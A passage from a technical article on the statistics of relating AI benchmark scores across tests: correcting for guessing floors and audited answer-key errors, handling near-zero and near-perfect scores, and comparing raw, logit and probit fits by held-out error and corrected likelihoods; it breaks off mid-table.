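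Even the number of options can be uncertain. The leaderboard used a chance score of 10% for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with nominally ten options per question. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, forum user ekurtic pointed out that 17% of the questions have only three to nine options, so the true chance score is somewhere between 10.2% and 14%. The difference hardly matters for a model that scores 80%, but a model that scores 15% has a corrected logit of −2.8 if the chance score is set to 10% and −4.4 if it is set to 14%. ekurtic suggested grouping the questions by number of options and rescaling each group separately. If only the total score is available, a reasonable value for $c$ is the average of one over the number of options across all questions.

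Weak models may also do better than blind guessing because some questions give their answers away. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged shortcuts in 9% of the MMLU questions it checked and 21% of those from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. In the extreme case, where a model with no other knowledge exploits every shortcut, OpenBookQA's floor would be 41% instead of 25%. This effect can be visible in a plot if the weakest models level off clearly above $c$.

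### Estimating the reachable maximum from audits

A test's format doesn't show how many of its answer keys are wrong, so someone has to check them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports an expert check of GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, and marks 7 as unreliable. If no model can earn marks on those seven, the reachable maximum $u$ is 96.5%. The best score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard on 1 September 2026 was 95.45%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After allowing for guessing, the logit of that score is 2.7 if $u$ is 100% and 4.2 if $u$ is 96.5%.

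In an earlier post hosted by NYU, GPQA's creators suggested a much lower ceiling of 74%, the rate at which experts agreed on the answer, because the other questions probably contained mistakes. Models have since scored more than 20 points higher, so most of those questions must have had usable answer keys. Experts can disagree because a question is hard, so an analyst who counts each disagreement as a wrong key will set $u$ too low.

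A small audit leaves a wide margin of error. *CHIRP* (2025) checked 100 random questions from GQA, a test about the contents of photographs, and found 9 wrong answers in the key. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 3.4% to 14.6%, so $u$ could be anywhere from 85.4% to 96.6%. Without a correction for guessing, a score of 85% would have a logit of 5.4 if $u$ is 85.4% and 2.0 if $u$ is 96.6%.

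Many auditors save work by checking only suspicious questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that the answer key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used correlations between models' answers to flag fifty questions per benchmark for experts to review. The experts found that up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed because of ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or faulty automatic marking.

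These methods are good at finding errors, but counting only the confirmed errors underestimates the total. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) also checked unflagged questions and found that 3% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 81% of the flagged ones. At these rates, if a method flagged a tenth of a benchmark, 8.1% of all questions would be flagged and faulty and another 2.7% would be faulty but unflagged, so the count would miss a quarter of the errors.

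A model can also get the mark when the key is wrong, by matching the wrong label. Land found one reward model (a model trained to judge other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. Contamination could explain this. If 5% of labels were wrong, the maximum score at these rates would be 98.9% for that model and 96.9% for its peers, so no single value of $u$ would suit them all.

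### When half the questions are faulty

The highest reachable score can be far lower than in these examples. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They kept only 116 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, which implies a maximum of about 57.4%. They also measured the models on the questions they kept, so their results provide a rough test of the rescaling. The third column below divides each original score by this maximum, ignoring guessing.

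| Model | Original score | Rescaled | Measured on the 116 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 82% | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 82% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 71% | 64.9% |

The rescaled scores are 4 to 6 points too high, probably because the models earned some marks on the dropped questions. They are still much closer than the original scores, which are 24 to 31 points too low. The audit is biased because Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions stayed in the test if the model happened to match the answer key.

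Their results on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, show that the marking can matter more than the questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Auditors worked out their own solutions to 56 of them, because the official ones aren't public. With the original wording and the new marking, the model scored 82.6%. A value of $u$ therefore applies only to a benchmark with a particular grader, and an analyst shouldn't use it for scores marked differently.

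A low best score doesn't show that the maximum achievable score is much higher. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs. In the part that doesn't come from ImageNet, the best model scored 42.5%, or 53.0% when corrected labels also counted as right. Across the whole benchmark, 42% to 48% of the top five models' errors were on images flagged as mislabeled. However, two AI judges did much of the flagging, and they missed almost all the labeling errors that a human annotator found in a related set, ImageNet-A. A maximum estimated from AI judges alone may therefore be too high.

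### Fixed limits and fitted limits

Another option is to fit the limits along with the slope and intercept. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) predict benchmark scores from model size and the amount of training data. Their curve has a lower limit that they can either fit, anywhere from 0 to 1, or fix in advance, but it has no separate parameter for an upper limit below 100%.

Fitting a limit works only if some of the models are close to it. Suppose the models on a plot all score between 12% and 50% on A, and A and B are equally hard, so that the true curve is simply $B = A$. Now fit a curve that levels off at 80% on B and make it agree with the true one at both ends of that range:

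$$B = 0.8\,\sigma\bigl(0.51 + 1.13 \operatorname{logit}(A)\bigr)$$

Between 12% and 50%, the two curves are never more than 1.3 points apart. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone moves a score of 30% by about 3 points, so it would take a great many models to tell the curves apart. But for a model that scores 88% on A, one curve predicts 88% on B and the other 75%. Within the range of the data, a steeper slope makes up for a lower ceiling, so the curves differ noticeably only outside that range. The same happens at low scores when every model on the plot is strong.

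A related shortcut is to use the best score so far as $u$, as Akhtar and colleagues do when they test for saturation. In a mapping, this would make the leading model's logit infinite, and the next record would exceed the supposed maximum.

Most analysts fix the limits, though not always at the right values. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) fit sigmoids that run from 0 to 100%. They acknowledge in a footnote that errors in a benchmark could keep scores below 100%, and that scores on four-option tests typically start at 25%. On their scale, a model that guesses every answer on a four-option test has a logit of −1.1, the same as a model that solves a quarter of a free-response test.

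Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses the same framework for a regularly updated index of AI capabilities, has since added both corrections. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index rescales scores so that chance becomes 0 and, where the error rate is known, the highest possible score becomes 1. The index then applies an ordinary logistic curve to the rescaled scores, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. The largest known correction is for the first version of FrontierMath, where 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had errors, so a score of 50% becomes 88%.

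That error rate also changes how to interpret an earlier finding. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled all its runs and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. The same percentage of Tier 1 to 3 problems was later found to be sound. The match may be partly a coincidence, but many of the problems that seemed out of reach could have been faulty.

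*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent extension of the index, fixes the guessing floors in advance but has no ceilings. It lists them as further work because, without them, the fit can make a saturated benchmark look extremely difficult.

For most plots, it makes sense to fix $c$ from the format and $u$ from an audit, then repeat the fit with the highest and lowest values of $u$ that the audit allows. If a bend or a group of large residuals appears at one value of $u$ but not another, the scores aren't enough to determine whether the models or the answer keys caused it.

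### Scores below chance

Some models score worse than random guessing. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b on GPQA Diamond, where chance is 25%. These models often failed to give their answers in the required format, and such answers are marked wrong. Refusals lower a score in the same way.

If a share $r$ of a model's answers can be marked, and those questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its expected score is

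$$p = r\,\bigl[c + (u-c)\,k\bigr]$$

Both limits are multiplied by $r$. A model that guesses every answer but formats only 52% of them correctly scores 13%. Lowering $c$ for the whole test would be a mistake, because the other models still have a floor of 25%.

A score below $c$ has no corrected logit. Hugging Face sets such scores to zero after rescaling, which works for a leaderboard average but still leaves an infinite logit. Fitting the curve to the raw percentages on B keeps a model with such a score in the data and gives it a finite residual, if its A score is within the limits. But that residual would mostly measure formatting, so it is better to read the model's answers and mark them again.

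Scores slightly below the 25% expected from guessing may need no explanation. Random guessing on 198 four-option questions gives scores with a standard deviation of about 3 points. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives 22% on GPQA Diamond for a group of skilled people without specialist training, which could be due to bad luck or tempting wrong options. A score of 13% is about four standard deviations below 25%, too low to be plausibly explained by bad luck.

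Formatting failures are harder to notice when they happen to strong models. *The Metanym Game* (2026) first ran GPQA Diamond with a limit on answer length that cut many responses short. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of 198 questions right, or 41%, with 103 unreadable responses. On a plot, it would have looked like a mediocre model.

Dividing by the share of readable answers doesn't always correct the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 86.3% of its readable answers, and on 86.7% of the questions that could be marked after a second attempt, so dividing would have worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 81.8% of its readable answers but only 59% of the retried ones, because the responses that ran too long were mostly to harder questions. This brought its combined score down to 77%.

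A faulty marking program can also put top marks out of reach. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that could extract answers from only 44% of Qwen-2.5-7B's responses to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The program counted the rest as wrong, so the model could not have scored above 44% even if all its answers had been correct. The paper recommends relying on such a program only if it can read at least 95% of answers.

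These faults can create a false pattern in a plot of paired scores. In Hugging Face's comparison of GSM8K with the hardest problems from MATH, several models scored 0 on GSM8K but did well on the harder test. The GSM8K run had cut off each response at the first colon, which penalised models that explained their work. The models that scored 0 formed a column at the left edge of the plot, where they would have had large positive residuals from any fitted curve.

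### Partial credit

Some benchmarks give partial credit, so their scores aren't shares of correct answers. Ho and colleagues' data include average progress through a set of games (BALROG), a mean rubric score for writing, and a weighted score for computer tasks. The rescaling still applies if $c$ is the average credit for a random or empty attempt and $u$ is the credit for the best possible one. Neither can be calculated from the number of answer options. Measuring $c$ for a game requires running a player that makes random moves. For a writing rubric, $u$ depends on the judge, who may never give full marks.

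When tasks give partial credit, a mean score of 50% could come from a model that solves half the tasks completely or from one that gets halfway through all of them, so the corrected logit of the score is not the log-odds of a correct answer. The sigmoid is then only a convenient curve with two limits, and the derivation from question difficulties gives no reason to expect a straight line.

Partial credit doesn't protect against marking errors either. PHYBench, one of the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, gives credit according to how closely a formula resembles the reference solution. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the reference solution was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the model received no credit.

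## Handling models that score near zero or near full marks

Models that score near the curve's limits are hard to use in a fit, even when those limits are set correctly. The test barely separates these models, so small, partly random differences determine their positions on the plot. A cluster of them flattens a line fitted on the raw scale, and even a few can dominate the fit on a logit or probit scale.

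The foundation ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, which have both a floor and a ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on three of them. The first two consist of visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals a model must work out by playing. Ten of the recent models score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but they range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the seven with ARC-AGI-3 scores range from 35% to 100% on that test. If ARC-AGI-1 is on the horizontal axis, these ten models form a vertical line, and any curve gives them all the same predicted score.

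On a plot of ARC-AGI-3 scores against ARC-AGI-2 scores, the weaker models form a row along the bottom. The nine that score below 82% on ARC-AGI-2 span 29 points on that test, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores all fall between 0.17% and 10.05%. A straight line through their raw scores has a slope of 0.09. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2. From that score, the straight line predicts 5.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and a logit line through the same nine models predicts 30%. Fable 5.2's ARC-AGI-3 score is 97.7% in ARC Prize's table and 81.2% on a stricter setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

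The logit line is also more sensitive to the lowest-scoring model, Mercury 3 Preview, which scored 0.17%. Leaving it out lowers the logit line's prediction from 30% to 23%, and the raw line's from 5.5% to 5.3%.

### How noisy a transformed score is

If a model answers $n$ questions and gets a share $p$ right, the standard error of its score is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small change in $p$ changes the logit by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives the approximate standard error of the logit:

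$$\text{SE}(\operatorname{logit} p) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

For a strong model, this is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of wrong answers. The table gives the values for a test of 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond.

| Score | Standard error in points | In logits | In probits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

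As a score rises from 50% to 99%, its error shrinks fivefold on the raw scale and grows fivefold on the logit scale. Ordinary least squares treats every point as equally reliable, which is wrong on all three scales. This matters more on logit axes, because the noisiest points are also the furthest from the centre of the plot, so they have the most leverage on the slope.

The formula also oversimplifies at the extremes, where gaining a correct answer and losing one change the logit by different amounts. A model with two wrong answers out of 198 has a logit of 4.6. One more correct answer would raise it by 0.7, and one fewer would lower it by 0.4.

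This standard error treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. Repeated runs on the same questions vary less than this if the model reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. Differences in how the test was run add to this error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can shift by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points between harnesses (the software that puts the questions to the model). A 3-point shift equals 0.12 logits for a model that moves from 50% to 53%, and 1.4 logits for one that moves from 96% to 99%.

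ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort on two setups. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Scores run from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. In logits, the standard setup's 45-point range becomes 2.1 and the adapter's 3-point range becomes 3.5. On a logit plot, the spread across effort levels would therefore look larger with the adapter, though its highest effort level scored below its third highest.

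Random error in the A scores also biases the fitted slope towards zero, because it spreads the points sideways without moving them up or down. If the true logits on A have a standard deviation of 1 across models and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.33, the fitted slope is about a tenth too shallow.

### Full marks have no logit

A model that gets everything right or everything wrong has an infinite logit, so analysts often clip its score to a value just inside the limits. The choice of value is arbitrary but strongly affects the logit. If a model answers all 30 questions of an AIME-sized test correctly, its logit is 4.6 when the score is clipped to 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999, and 9.2 at 0.9999.

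The usual alternative is to add half a success and half a failure to each model's count. With $y$ correct answers out of $n$, the logit becomes

$$\log\frac{y + \tfrac12}{n - y + \tfrac12}$$

This formula gives 4.1 for 30 out of 30 and 6.0 for 198 out of 198. Unlike a fixed clipping value, it accounts for full marks being stronger evidence on the longer test. However, it gives a single value for the true logit, which the data hardly determine. A model with a true success rate of 90.5% would get 30 out of 30 one time in twenty, so the true logit could be as low as about 2.3, and the data set no upper bound on it.

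To see the effect on a fit, suppose six models take two equally hard tests, A and B, so the true logit line has a slope of 1. The A scores have no error. Five models score 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on both tests. The sixth scores 97% on A and gets 30 out of 30 on B, which a model with 97% accuracy would do about 40% of the time.

| Treatment of the B scores | Logit of 30/30 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
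| Clipped at 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| Clipped at 0.999 | 6.9 | 1.47 |
| Clipped at 0.9999 | 9.2 | 1.78 |
| Half a success and half a failure added | 4.1 | 1.06 |

With the most extreme clipping value, the line predicts a B score of 3% for the weakest model, which scored 10%, and 62% for the model that scored 50%. One ordinary result and a constant set in the code have made B look much steeper than A. Anyone who has to clip should repeat the fit with a second constant.

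### Leaving models out

Many analysts would drop models that score outside a band such as 10% to 90%. Dropping models by their A scores shortens the range of the fit but doesn't bias it, provided that the functional form is right and the A scores contain little noise. Dropping them by their B scores does bias it, because a weak model then stays in only if luck lifts its score above its true success rate. If B has 30 questions, about a fifth of the models with a true success rate of 5% will get at least three right and stay in under a 10% cut-off. These models score 11% on average, which raises the lower end of the fitted line and makes it too shallow.

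Dropping models can also leave very few scores to fit. ARC Prize's table has 19 ARC-AGI-3 scores dated July to November 2026. Nine are below 10%, six are above 90%, and four are in between.

### Weighting and counting

Weighting keeps every model but gives the noisy ones less influence. If sampling error were the only source of scatter, the right weight for a logit would be $np(1-p)$, which makes a model at 50% count 25 times as much as one at 99%. In the six-model example, these weights bring the slopes for the three clipping values down to between 1.00 and 1.03. More extreme clipped values get smaller weights, so the choice of clipping constant barely affects the slope.

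If these weights are calculated from the observed scores, they bias estimates near the ceiling downward. Among models with the same true ability, the unlucky ones have scores closer to 50% and so get more weight. For example, if models have a true success rate of 97% on a 30-question test and perfect scores get no weight, the weighted average logit is about 2.8, which corresponds to 94.5%. Calculating the weights from the fitted curve instead, then refitting and repeating until the curve stops changing, avoids this bias.

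Models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with sampling. One may be better at B than its A score suggests, for instance because its developer trained it on similar tasks. If this real scatter has a standard deviation of $\tau$ logits, the weight should be

$$w = \frac{1}{\tau^2 + \dfrac{1}{np(1-p)}}$$

With $\tau = 0.4$ and 198 questions, a model at 50% counts 3.7 times as much as one at 99%. Weights based on sampling error alone would raise that ratio to 25 and, on a long test, would discard much of what the strong models can contribute without good reason.

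Binomial regression avoids transforming the B score at all. It takes the number of correct answers, $y$ out of $n$, and chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make the observed counts as probable as possible. Each model adds

$$y \log q + (n-y)\log(1-q), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(A)$$

to the total, where $q$ is its predicted success rate on B. A model with 30 out of 30 adds $30 \log q$, which is finite and needs no clipping. In the example the slope comes out at 1.07. On a test with a guessing floor or faulty answer keys, $q$ can run between the corrected limits instead of 0 and 1.

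The method needs counts, but leaderboards often publish only percentages. If a score averages several runs, $n$ is still closer to the number of questions than to the number of answers, because repeated answers to the same question tend to agree. Plain binomial regression also assumes that $\tau$ is zero, so its standard errors are too small when models' true success rates vary around the curve. Most statistical software can estimate this extra scatter, for example with a beta-binomial model. The method also doesn't help with the horizontal axis, where a model with full marks on A still has no finite logit.

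### Treating the limit as "at least this much"

Censored regression, also called tobit regression, treats a score at the ceiling as a lower bound. The analyst assumes that the models' positions on B follow a line with normally distributed residuals of standard deviation $s$, and that the test records anything above a threshold $t$ as $t$. A model below the threshold enters the fit in the usual way. For a model at the threshold, the fit uses only the probability of getting that far,

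$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the line's prediction. If the line predicts a value well above $t$, this is close to 1 and the model has almost no influence. If the line predicts a value far below $t$, the model pulls it up. A row of models along the ceiling therefore no longer flattens the line, and the mirror image of the formula handles a floor.

Censored regression suits a clipped line, where scores stop abruptly at a limit. Real scores usually approach the limit gradually, so the ceiling already partly holds back a model at 97%, and the analyst has to choose the score $t$ at which to treat a model as having reached the limit. The results also depend on the assumption that residuals are normal, especially if half the models are at the limit, because the data don't show how far beyond it those models would have scored. For plain counts of right and wrong answers,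 binomial regression needs fewer assumptions.

### The flat part of the sigmoid

None of these methods can add information that the scores don't contain. Ho and colleagues warn of overestimated difficulties for new benchmarks with most of their scores on the "flat part of the sigmoid". The uncertainty ranges for these benchmarks are also much wider.

Scores near zero are weak evidence of where the curve reaches 50%. If two models are one unit apart on the capability scale, and the weaker gets 2 of 200 free-response questions right while the stronger gets 10, the logistic curve through these scores reaches 50% at 2.8 units above the weaker model. The standard error of the stronger model's count is about 3 questions. With 13 right instead of 10, the halfway point falls to 2.4 units, and with 7 right it rises to 3.6. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so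 the difference between 7 and 13 right answers moves the predicted date of reaching 50% by more than two years.

Bad luck raised the difficulty estimate by twice as much as good luck lowered it, which may partly explain why the errors tend to overstate difficulty. Ho and colleagues add to the problem by using least squares on raw scores. A curve that predicts 3% for a model that scored 1% has a residual of only 2 points, so a more accurate curve would barely improve the fit.

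Incomplete output can push scores towards zero, just as unreadable answers do. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, when a model fails to produce complete output, the remaining tasks count as incorrect.

### Moving to another test

The most informative remedy is to replace a test on which models score near zero or near full marks with an easier or harder one. For example, ARC-AGI-2 separates models that are tied on ARC-AGI-1. Switching tests costs money, and curves fitted to the old test don't apply to the new one. Models may also soon score near full marks on the new test. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model it had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

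Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near full marks even faster. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every frontier model tested scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The scores from September onwards are for the standard setup.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
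| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which also gives 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who fitted a curve that month had only scores below 1%, and the newer models scored no higher than the March leader. Such data put almost no upper limit on the difficulty. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records the 30% score of 24 July as a new high. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, so on the more generous setup, about six weeks separated the first score above 10% from the first above 90%.

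The standard setup, without an adapter, still separates the leading models. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one, while GPT-6.2 Astra drops from 100% to 70.3%. Stricter test conditions can therefore bring scores down from near full marks without any new questions. But every model on the plot must be tested under the same conditions, and ARC Prize's results table appears to mix the two setups, since it lists the adapter scores for both of these models.

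ARC-AGI-3 also needs different error bars. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Because the score isn't a share of correct answers, neither the logit formula above nor binomial regression applies directly. An analyst with the results for each game can instead resample the games with replacement many times, recalculate the score each time, and use the standard deviation of those scores as the standard error. This estimate is also unreliable close to 0 or 100%. If a model fails every game, for example, every resample scores zero, so the estimated standard error is zero too.

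## Choosing between a straight line on raw, logit and probit scales

After setting the limits and deciding how to treat the extreme models, an analyst still has to choose among three straight lines. The right choice depends on the shape of the link functions, which the analyst rarely knows, so the practical solution is to fit all three and see which best predicts models left out of the fit. This comparison is easy to get wrong because statistical software reports the quality of each fit in the units of that fit's scale.

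### Comparing the lines in score points

Residuals are in percentage points on the raw scale, in log-odds on the logit scale and in standard deviations on the probit scale. Percentage points are the natural common unit, since the purpose of the mapping is to predict a score. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Use the same models and the same corrected limits for every line. If the logit fit leaves out models with full marks and the raw fit keeps them, the errors aren't comparable.
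2. Leave out one model, fit each line to the others, and predict the missing B score.
3. Convert the logit and probit predictions back to percentages, and note how many points each prediction is off by.
4. Repeat this for every model and average the errors. The result is the held-out error.
5. Sort the models by release date, fit each line to the older ones only, and measure the error on the newest.

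Leaving out a model means leaving out all its versions. If the plot shows one model at six levels of reasoning effort and the analyst removes only one, the other five indicate roughly where the missing point should be. For this reason, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model in their table of scores.

Steps 4 and 5 can give very different impressions. Suppose six older models score 35%, 42%, 50%, 55%, 63% and 70% on A, and 19%, 21%, 30%, 33%, 40% and 50% on B. Two newer models score 82% and 91% on A, and 66% and 79% on B.

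| Line | Held-out error, older models | Prediction for the 82% model (actual 66%) | Prediction for the 91% model (actual 79%) | Average error, newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.7 points | 58.3% | 66.3% | 10.2 points |
| Logit | 1.7 points | 65.3% | 80.7% | 1.2 points |
| Probit | 1.9 points | 63.6% | 77.8% | 1.8 points |

On the older models, the raw line is worse than the logit line by only 1.0 point on average. The standard error, calculated from the six model-by-model differences, is about 0.6 points, so these models don't settle which line is better. On the newest models, the raw line is worse by 9 points. When an analyst leaves out one older model at a time, most of the predictions are for models with neighbours on both sides, where any reasonable curve does well. The newest models are usually the strongest, so predicting their scores means extending the line beyond the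 data.

There is a hint of the problem in the older models. The raw line's residuals are +2.3 points for both the weakest and strongest models, and zero or negative for the four in between. This pattern means the true relationship bends upwards. Plotting the residuals against A is worthwhile for every line, because an average error doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or systematic.

A logit or probit prediction converted back to a raw score estimates the median B score among models with that A score, not the mean. If the line predicts 90% and the models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, their mean score is about 89%. With a standard deviation of 1 logit, it is about 87%. The mean is lower because a model can fall much further below 90% than it can rise above it. Predicting the median minimises average absolute error, while predicting the mean minimises average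 squared error, so squared error slightly favours the raw line unless the analyst adjusts the converted predictions.

### Why R-squared can't rank the scales

R-squared, the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variance in B that the line accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the mean}}$$

On logit axes, the residual and total sums of squares are both in squared logits. The transformation therefore changes the variance to be explained as well as the residuals, so an R-squared of 0.99 in logits doesn't mean a better fit than 0.97 in points.

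A single extreme model can make a large difference to R-squared. Suppose five models score 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% on test A, and 45%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 55% on test B. R-squared is 0.64 on the raw scale and 0.63 on the logit scale. Adding a sixth model that scores 99.9% on both tests raises R-squared to 0.957 on the raw scale and 0.996 on the logit scale.

| | Raw line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|
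| R-squared, five models | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| R-squared, six models | 0.957 | 0.996 |
| Average residual in points, six models | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The raw and logit lines are almost equally far from the actual scores, although the logit line seems to leave only a tenth as much variance unexplained. The sixth model is almost 7 logits from the others, so it accounts for nearly all the variance in logits. Any line that passes close to it therefore gets an excellent R-squared, even though the other five models are as scattered as they were on the raw scale.

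Two fits with the same R-squared in logits can also have different errors in points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted a straight line in logits between each pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. Scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, Beyond AIME and BRUMO 2025, have a correlation of 0.994 in logits, which gives an R-squared of 0.99 in both directions. But the median error is 1.56 points when BRUMO scores predict Beyond AIME scores, and 0.29 points in the other direction. The models score closer to full marks on BRUMO, and near full marks a residual of a given size in logits corresponds to fewer points.

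Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn against reading much into a high correlation between two benchmarks when few models have scores on both. GDPval, a test of office work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99, but it is based on only five models, all strong. With so few points, a straight line will usually have an excellent R-squared on all three scales.

To compare the three lines fairly by R-squared, an analyst can convert each line's predictions to percentages and compute R-squared from those. The total variance is then the same for all three lines, so R-squared ranks them in the same order as their average squared error in percentage points. It still measures fit only on the models used to fit the lines, so it can't replace the test on held-out models.

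### The missing term in a likelihood

Statistical software often reports a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the data. Measures such as AIC (the Akaike information criterion) combine it with a penalty for the number of parameters. The reported values of these measures can't be compared directly between the raw, logit and probit scales, because a density depends on the units of measurement. Stretching a scale spreads the same probability over a longer interval, which lowers the density.

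The correction accounts for how much the transformation stretches the scale at each observed score. For a logit line with normally distributed residuals, the log-likelihood of the B scores themselves is

$$\log L_{\text{score}} = \log L_{\text{logit}} - \sum_i \log\bigl(B_i(1-B_i)\bigr)$$

and for a probit line it is

$$\log L_{\text{score}} = \log L_{\text{probit}} - \sum_i \log \varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(B_i)\bigr)$$

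where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. If the logit uses a chance score $c$ and a reachable maximum $u$, then $(B_i-c)(u-B_i)/(u-c)$ takes the place of $B_i(1-B_i)$.

For the six older models in the example, with B scores written as fractions, the correction reverses the ranking:

| Line | Log-likelihood as printed | Correction | Corrected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
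| Raw | 15.8 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Probit | 11.1 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| Logit | 8.3 | 9.6 | 17.9 |

In the printed values, the raw line appears best by a wide margin. If the analyst had written the raw scores as percentages instead of fractions, the raw line's printed value would have been −11.9, putting it last. The correction stops the units from affecting the differences. The logit line is then ahead of the raw line by 2.1, which is modest evidence, and ahead of the probit line by 0.3, which is hardly any.

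Binomial regression needs no such correction, because the number of correct answers is the same whichever curve predicts the success rate. An analyst who has the counts can therefore fit all three curves this way and compare their likelihoods directly, provided each fit allows for extra scatter in the same way.

### Where logit and probit part

Multiplying every transformed score by a constant doesn't affect whether points lie on a straight line. The logit of a score is nearly a constant multiple of its probit in the middle of the range, so the two scales are nearly equivalent there for this purpose.

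| Score | Logit divided by probit |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.60 |
| 75% | 1.63 |
| 90% | 1.71 |
| 95% | 1.79 |
| 99% | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 2.24 |

The ratios are the same for the mirror-image scores below 50%. Between 10% and 90% the ratio varies by only about 7%, a difference that is rarely visible in a plot with a few dozen noisy points. Outside that range, the logit grows faster and faster relative to the probit.

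The reason is that the logit inverts the cumulative curve of the logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The logistic tails shrink roughly like $e^{-x}$, and the normal tails roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$. The BenchPress paper reverses this when it describes the probit as similar to the logit "but with heavier tails", though its formulas for the two transformations are correct.

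The heavier tails of the logistic link function mean that a model's last few errors disappear more slowly as its ability rises. Suppose a gain in ability raises a model's score from 50% to 90%. A second gain of the same size lowers its failure rate to 1.2% if the link function is logistic and 0.5% if it is normal. A third lowers it to 0.14% and 0.006%, respectively.

These differences are tiny in points when scores on both tests are near full marks. They are larger when one test is much harder than the other, so that a model is in the tail on A and in the middle on B. For example, if the odds of a correct answer on B are a twentieth of the odds on A, models that score 80% and 90% on A score 17% and 31% on B. For a model that scores 99% on A, a logit line through those two models predicts 83% on B, and a probit line predicts 73%.

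Scores near 99% are also the noisiest in logits, so the models that could best help distinguish between the scales have the least reliable scores. If logit and probit have about the same held-out error but give different predictions for a new model, it's more honest to report both predictions than to choose one scale because its error is lower in the third decimal place.

### The image-classifier comparisons

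The longest-running evidence comes from image classifiers tested on an original image set and a newer copy of it. The table gives the R-squared of a straight-line fit on each scale.

| Comparison | Test pair | Raw | Probit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
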